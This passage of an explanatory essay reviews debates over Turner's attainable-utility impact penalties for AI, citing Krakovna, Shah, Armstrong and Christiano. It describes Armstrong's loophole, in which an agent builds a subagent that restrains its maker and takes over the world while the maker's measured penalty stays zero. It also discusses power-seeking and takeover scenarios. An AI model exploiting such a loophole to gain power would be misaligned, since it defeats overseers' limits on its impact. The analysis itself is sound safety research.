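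In the takeover example, the agent did the one-step job over a fourfold range of λ, so the objection doesn't hold in every case. But when the job took five steps, the agent switched straight from takeover to doing nothing, as Krakovna expected. Krakovna proposed a test that would show which result is typical. An agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. It would pass if it chose the first option at some λ.

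Krakovna also objected that an agent penalized only for its own gains has no reason to avoid ordinary side effects. It could destroy every green pattern in SafeLife without penalty, because doing so wouldn't make it any better at its task. Turner agreed that the new penalty was wildly inappropriate for problems like SafeLife, and said it was meant for superintelligent agents, whose main danger is that they seek power. The good SafeLife results came from the original measure, so they aren't evidence for equation 5. Turner also accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that the equations didn't work as well as hoped, though he still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

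In 2021 another commenter asked how such an agent could do anything that earns reward only after several steps. If an agent is rewarded for paperclips but at first can only move its arm toward the wire, it seems to have no reason to start. Turner answered that the agent maximizes its total discounted reward, so it can take unrewarded steps that lead to later reward. But he agreed that the penalty for those steps might be severe and called it weird to penalize an agent for moving toward its objective.

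He had wanted the agent to use the resources it already had without acquiring many more, like a hiker at an elevation of 1,050 feet who may walk anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Equation 5 didn't capture this, and he doubted that any simple formula would. By then he thought that penalizing gains in the agent's own ability was worse than penalizing average gains across many goals.

### Subagents and training rewards

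The objections so far are that equation 5 penalizes useful work too much, but Stuart Armstrong showed that it can also penalize a catastrophe too little. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so an agent could build a second agent to pursue its goal and then do nothing forever. The second agent could take over the world while the first agent's penalty stayed at zero.

Building the second agent should incur a large penalty, since each step makes the original agent better able to achieve its goal. A commenter called Ofer first raised this problem, and Armstrong's answer was to program the second agent so that a delay makes no difference. Suppose construction takes ten turns. If the second agent is ready on time, it spends turn 11 restraining its maker and starts maximizing on turn 12. If its maker pauses for a turn, it is ready after turn 11 and still starts maximizing on turn 12. Continuing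 and pausing are then equally good for the task, so the numerator in equation 5 is zero and construction incurs no penalty.

A catastrophe's measured impact can therefore be far below its real impact, and too low to pass the buffer tests. Armstrong thought the underlying problem was that an agent can restrict its own future actions and so change what the formula counts as attainable, and Turner basically agreed. Going back to auxiliary rewards wouldn't solve this, because the agent could again build a device that holds its measured abilities constant. In the 2022 thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that none of the thesis's approaches reliably prevents power-seeking.

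Turner later added a warning to his post on equation 5 that it treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he had come to see as a serious misconception. In training, a reward determines how strongly each experience changes the model, and the resulting model may not have the reward as its goal. The buffer theorem applies to agents that choose the plan with the best score after the penalty. The nine-step planners in the gridworlds calculated such a score, but the SafeLife agents only learned from one. Training a model with even a perfect impact measure and the right λ would shape what it learns, but wouldn't guarantee that it weighs utility against impact when it acts.

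## Whether an impact limit can be safe and useful without knowing human values

Shah's doubts about own-reward AUP fit a broader claim. In 2018 Shah had argued that no impact measure could both prevent every catastrophe and let the AI do useful work unless it used information about human values. Turner wanted a measure that didn't need this information, because a safeguard that relied on teaching an AI human values could fail if the teaching failed.

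Shah said this was an unproven belief, but thought the argument was good enough that anyone proposing a measure should explain why it didn't apply. By March 2019 Shah was putting it more mildly, saying that the three demands were hard to satisfy together and that research on impact measures usually included little discussion of usefulness.

### A penalty that permits nothing

Turner's 2018 list of requirements for an impact measure didn't include allowing the agent to act. Shah showed why this omission mattered with a deliberately bad measure. Suppose utility can't exceed 1, doing nothing has a utility of 0, and the measure assigns a penalty of 2 to everything except doing nothing. Any other plan then scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, while doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. The measure is safe and needs no information about human values, but it is useless.

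Turner objected that a measure treating every departure from inaction as impactful failed another requirement on the list, that impact should be a natural concept. Shah replied that naturalness is subjective, and that this measure seemed more natural than AUP's practice of penalizing gains and losses alike. Whether or not it is natural, a measure that stops the AI from doing anything is clearly bad.

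Weakening the penalty doesn't fix this measure. If the designers multiply the penalty by a λ below 0.5, a plan with a utility of 1 beats doing nothing. But every plan has the same penalty, so the agent picks the one with the highest utility, even if it is catastrophic. The impact ratio is 1, and as λ falls the agent goes straight from doing nothing to maximizing utility. Turner's later requirement that reasonable plans be nearby rules this measure out.

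### Go, elder care and a virus laboratory

Shah also imagined a world where people valued human superiority at games so much that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would count as a catastrophe. AlphaGo would do the same things in that world as in ours, so a measure that ignores values must give it the same score in both. The measure would therefore either block a harmless program in our world or allow a catastrophe in the imagined one.

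Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still preserve their ability to win later, for example by switching the agent off. A single defeat does permanent damage only if people want humans never to lose, and he doubted that people have such a goal. AUP would probably let the program play, so it would not be safe in Shah's imagined world. If Turner is right about people's goals, an impact limit could be both safe and useful in the actual world without knowing human values in full. It would still rest on an assumption about those values, though a far weaker one than a full account of them.

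Another commenter suggested that people may have goals of this kind, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner agreed that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, but he considered that a separate problem.

Designing an elder-care robot is a more ordinary task. Shah tentatively claimed that AUP couldn't do it in a low-impact way, or that if it could, AUP would also let an agent with some other goal cause a catastrophe. The agent would only produce a design, but people might learn enough from it to build a dangerous AI. If the impact measure counts what people could do with the design, it may block this useful work. If it doesn't, the agent could hand over a far more dangerous design just as freely, so AUP wouldn't be safe.

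Turner thought AUP had a way to tell these designs apart. An agent can achieve very little once people switch it off, so anything that would make them do so changes its attainable utilities and incurs a penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid what people would disapprove of, without being told what they value. Shah liked this feature, but thought that if it was strong enough to solve the problem, AUP was a method for learning values and would fail the demand for independence from them. Turner replied that the designers still wouldn't have to supply any information about values. Both points hold, since the designers don't have to supply this information, but the penalty works only if people notice a bad action and respond to it.

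Disapproval also does little to help an agent act on people's behalf. Shah gave the example of an asteroid about to wipe out humanity. The AI might know that people want the asteroid stopped but be unable to stop it within its impact limit.

Krakovna's example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If one escaped by accident, the resulting pandemic could kill most or all life on the planet without giving the AI any power. Under own-reward AUP, the AI is penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at designing viruses, but not for the pandemic, unless that also helps it design viruses. The measure therefore fails to ensure safety in this case and also discourages useful study. The original AUP would penalize the pandemic if it changed the AI's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, perhaps because nobody was left to run the laboratory, but whether it did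 would depend on what those goals were.

Krakovna pointed out that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be global catastrophes without anyone taking over the world. Accidents like these could fall outside Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is about power-seeking. Designers could add a specific penalty for releasing a virus, but they would be using their knowledge of what people value, and they would have to think of every similar accident in advance.

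A crude measure can even rank the harmful option as the safer one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for waste by mass. Suppose two reactions each make 10 points' worth of product, one releasing 1 ton of poison and the other 3 tons of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per ton, the poisonous reaction scores 10 − λ and the harmless one 10 − 3λ. Because the poisonous reaction has only 1/3 of the measured impact, the AI prefers it at every λ between 0 and 10, and above 10 it shuts down the plant. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a measure must consider whether a side effect is good or bad. Otherwise it would also discourage an AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

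### Turner's case for a value-neutral measure

Turner could reply that attainable utility is a better measure of impact than mass. He distinguishes events that matter only to agents with particular goals from those that matter to agents in general, such as a meteor hitting Earth. Poisoning a region resembles the meteor more than releasing oxygen does, because it leaves people less able to do almost anything there. If every real catastrophe makes many different goals harder to achieve, and ordinary useful work doesn't, a measure could separate the two without knowing which goals people have.

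He also thought critics were confusing goals with methods. In 2018 he said that nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in a low-impact way, only particular methods that AUP ruled out. A measure fails the usefulness demand only if it rules out every acceptable method for a job people need done. Shah offered the elder-care robot's work as an example of such a job, but the two of them didn't settle whether it qualified.

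More generally, Turner distrusted early claims of impossibility. He thought believing them was a large part of why earlier work on impact measures had been so difficult. It is hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it," and he had worked on his own formulation for only two months. Shah agreed that caution was needed but thought a specific obstacle calls for a specific answer. For example, if today's AIs can't form abstractions, someone with a plan for building a much more general AI should explain how it will form them or why it doesn't need to.

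Shah wasn't reassured by the lack of a clear counterexample either. If a formula doesn't capture the idea behind it, there may well be a case where it fails, even if nobody has found one. Armstrong's second agent, which lets its maker avoid the penalty on gaining power, supports Shah's argument. But it doesn't show that every measure must fail. Turner answered the general claim by saying that some measure nobody has thought of might work, and that answer is still reasonable.

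### When good outcomes also change the world

Turner challenged the critics to describe a terrible scenario with low objective impact. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, answered by questioning whether the good scenarios would have low impact. Turner later quoted the reply in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a question he posted to collect researchers' doubts.

Christiano wants AI to help people through a dangerous period by designing and enforcing agreements on risky technology, negotiating, building better-aligned AI and improving institutions. Christiano fears a scenario where AI makes the world change faster and faster. People understand less and less of what is happening and have to rely on AI to get anything done, until they can no longer choose where they are going. They don't stop to regain control, because they don't believe everyone else would wait.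 This could end in a sudden catastrophe, but Christiano thought it more likely that the world would go off course over months or years. AI transforms the world in both the good and the bad scenario, and it is unclear why the bad one should have more impact.

The objection is directly relevant to the buffer theorem. Suppose guiding the world well has an impact of 10 and guiding it badly has an impact of 12, so the impact ratio is 1.2. Even with no buffer, the simple test requires a utility gap of at least 0.83 between the best and worst acceptable plans. The refined test is impossible to pass, because its left side can't exceed 0.2.

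The stronger bound that compares a catastrophe with the best reasonable plan can guarantee a safe range for R only if the objective scores good plans far above inadequate ones. For example, if guiding the world well scores 0.95 and every inadequate plan scores less than 0.1, the top of the safe range is 3.4 times its bottom. Designers can write an objective like that for making ten paperclips. To write one for guiding the world, they would need to know in advance what doing it well involves, and an impact measure is supposed to help designers who don't know that. Even this bound guarantees nothing if the bad outcome has less impact than the good one.

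Christiano did see a use for low-impact AI in a situation where people could build an AI that would quickly transform the world, but had all agreed not to and were mainly worried about doing it by accident. He considered this situation coherent and worth planning for, but unlikely and without precedent.

Turner replied that impact limits could slow the change down. Each agent could push the world only a small amount in a given direction, and a good measure would keep the agents' combined impact from exceeding the sum of their allowances. But a thousand agents with an allowance of 1 each could still have a total impact of 1,000, so someone would also have to limit the number of agents.

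Turner also hoped that limited agents could help researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem by serving as oracles that answer technical questions. This is probably the best answer to Christiano, because the AI wouldn't have to guide the world itself. But Turner acknowledged that using an oracle's answers wouldn't ordinarily be low impact. This raises the elder-care problem again, since a measure that ignores what people do with the answers also ignores the harm they could do with them.

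### Using some information about values

Krakovna takes a position between Shah's and Turner's. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a measure probably can't be useful if it contains no information about values, but didn't think it had to exclude that information. Designers could build some human preferences into the measure without first teaching the AI everything people want.

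Human values could be included in how the AI describes the world. If a measure counts the position of every air molecule, almost any action has an enormous impact. Krakovna suggested using the coarsest description that still captures the differences people care about, such as whether a vase is red or green. A household robot might learn these distinctions while doing its ordinary work, and designers could then use them to define the measure. Designers could also give more weight to the auxiliary goals that matter more to people.

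Krakovna wasn't certain that this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but thought it might at least make the AI's objective easier to understand, because one identifiable part of it would be about avoiding impact. Naiff and Goel give three reasons to think it is easier:

- The measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions. For the rest, it only has to steer the agent away, and it is safer to overestimate impact than to underestimate it.
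- It can use rough proxies. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.
- People agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. Supporters and opponents of an invasion can both see that it is a major event. Where people disagree, the designers can use the highest estimate.

These are good reasons to expect that a safe measure is easier to learn than a full set of values, but weaker reasons to expect the same of a useful one. Overestimating the impact of a catastrophe does no harm, but overestimating the impact of reasonable plans lowers the impact ratio. If a catastrophe has an impact of 10 and a useful plan has an impact of 2, the ratio is 5. If the most cautious person consulted rates the plan at 8 and the catastrophe still at 10, the ratio falls to 1.25. Designers therefore need people to agree on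 which large projects are harmless as well as which events are disasters.

### Turner's probabilities and later views

At the end of *Reframing Impact* in 2020, Turner gave probabilities for several of his claims.

| Claim | Turner's probability |
|---|---|
| A simple formula can specify an objective that avoids catastrophe | 25% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for AI below human level on an extremely wide range of real tasks | 65% |
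| For superhuman AI, penalizing gains in the agent's own ability works better than penalizing gains in its ability to pursue other goals | 65% |
| Pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it prevents catastrophe, if the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 85% |

Together with the 70% he gave the conjecture, the last figure implies about a 60% chance that both the conjecture is true and the idea behind own-reward AUP prevents catastrophe. He was much less confident that anyone could turn such an idea into a simple formula.

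By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about using impact limits on advanced AI, even if someone found the right measure. He told AXRP that competition would push companies to allow more impact, and that one of them would probably allow too much. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 64%. A wide safe range for R doesn't remove this danger, because a company can get more out of its AI by going beyond the range.

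In a 2022 look back at his doctoral work, Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he was still proud of the SafeLife results. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. Krakovna, who had also moved on to other work, replied that impact measures weren't very useful for alignment except in clarifying concepts.
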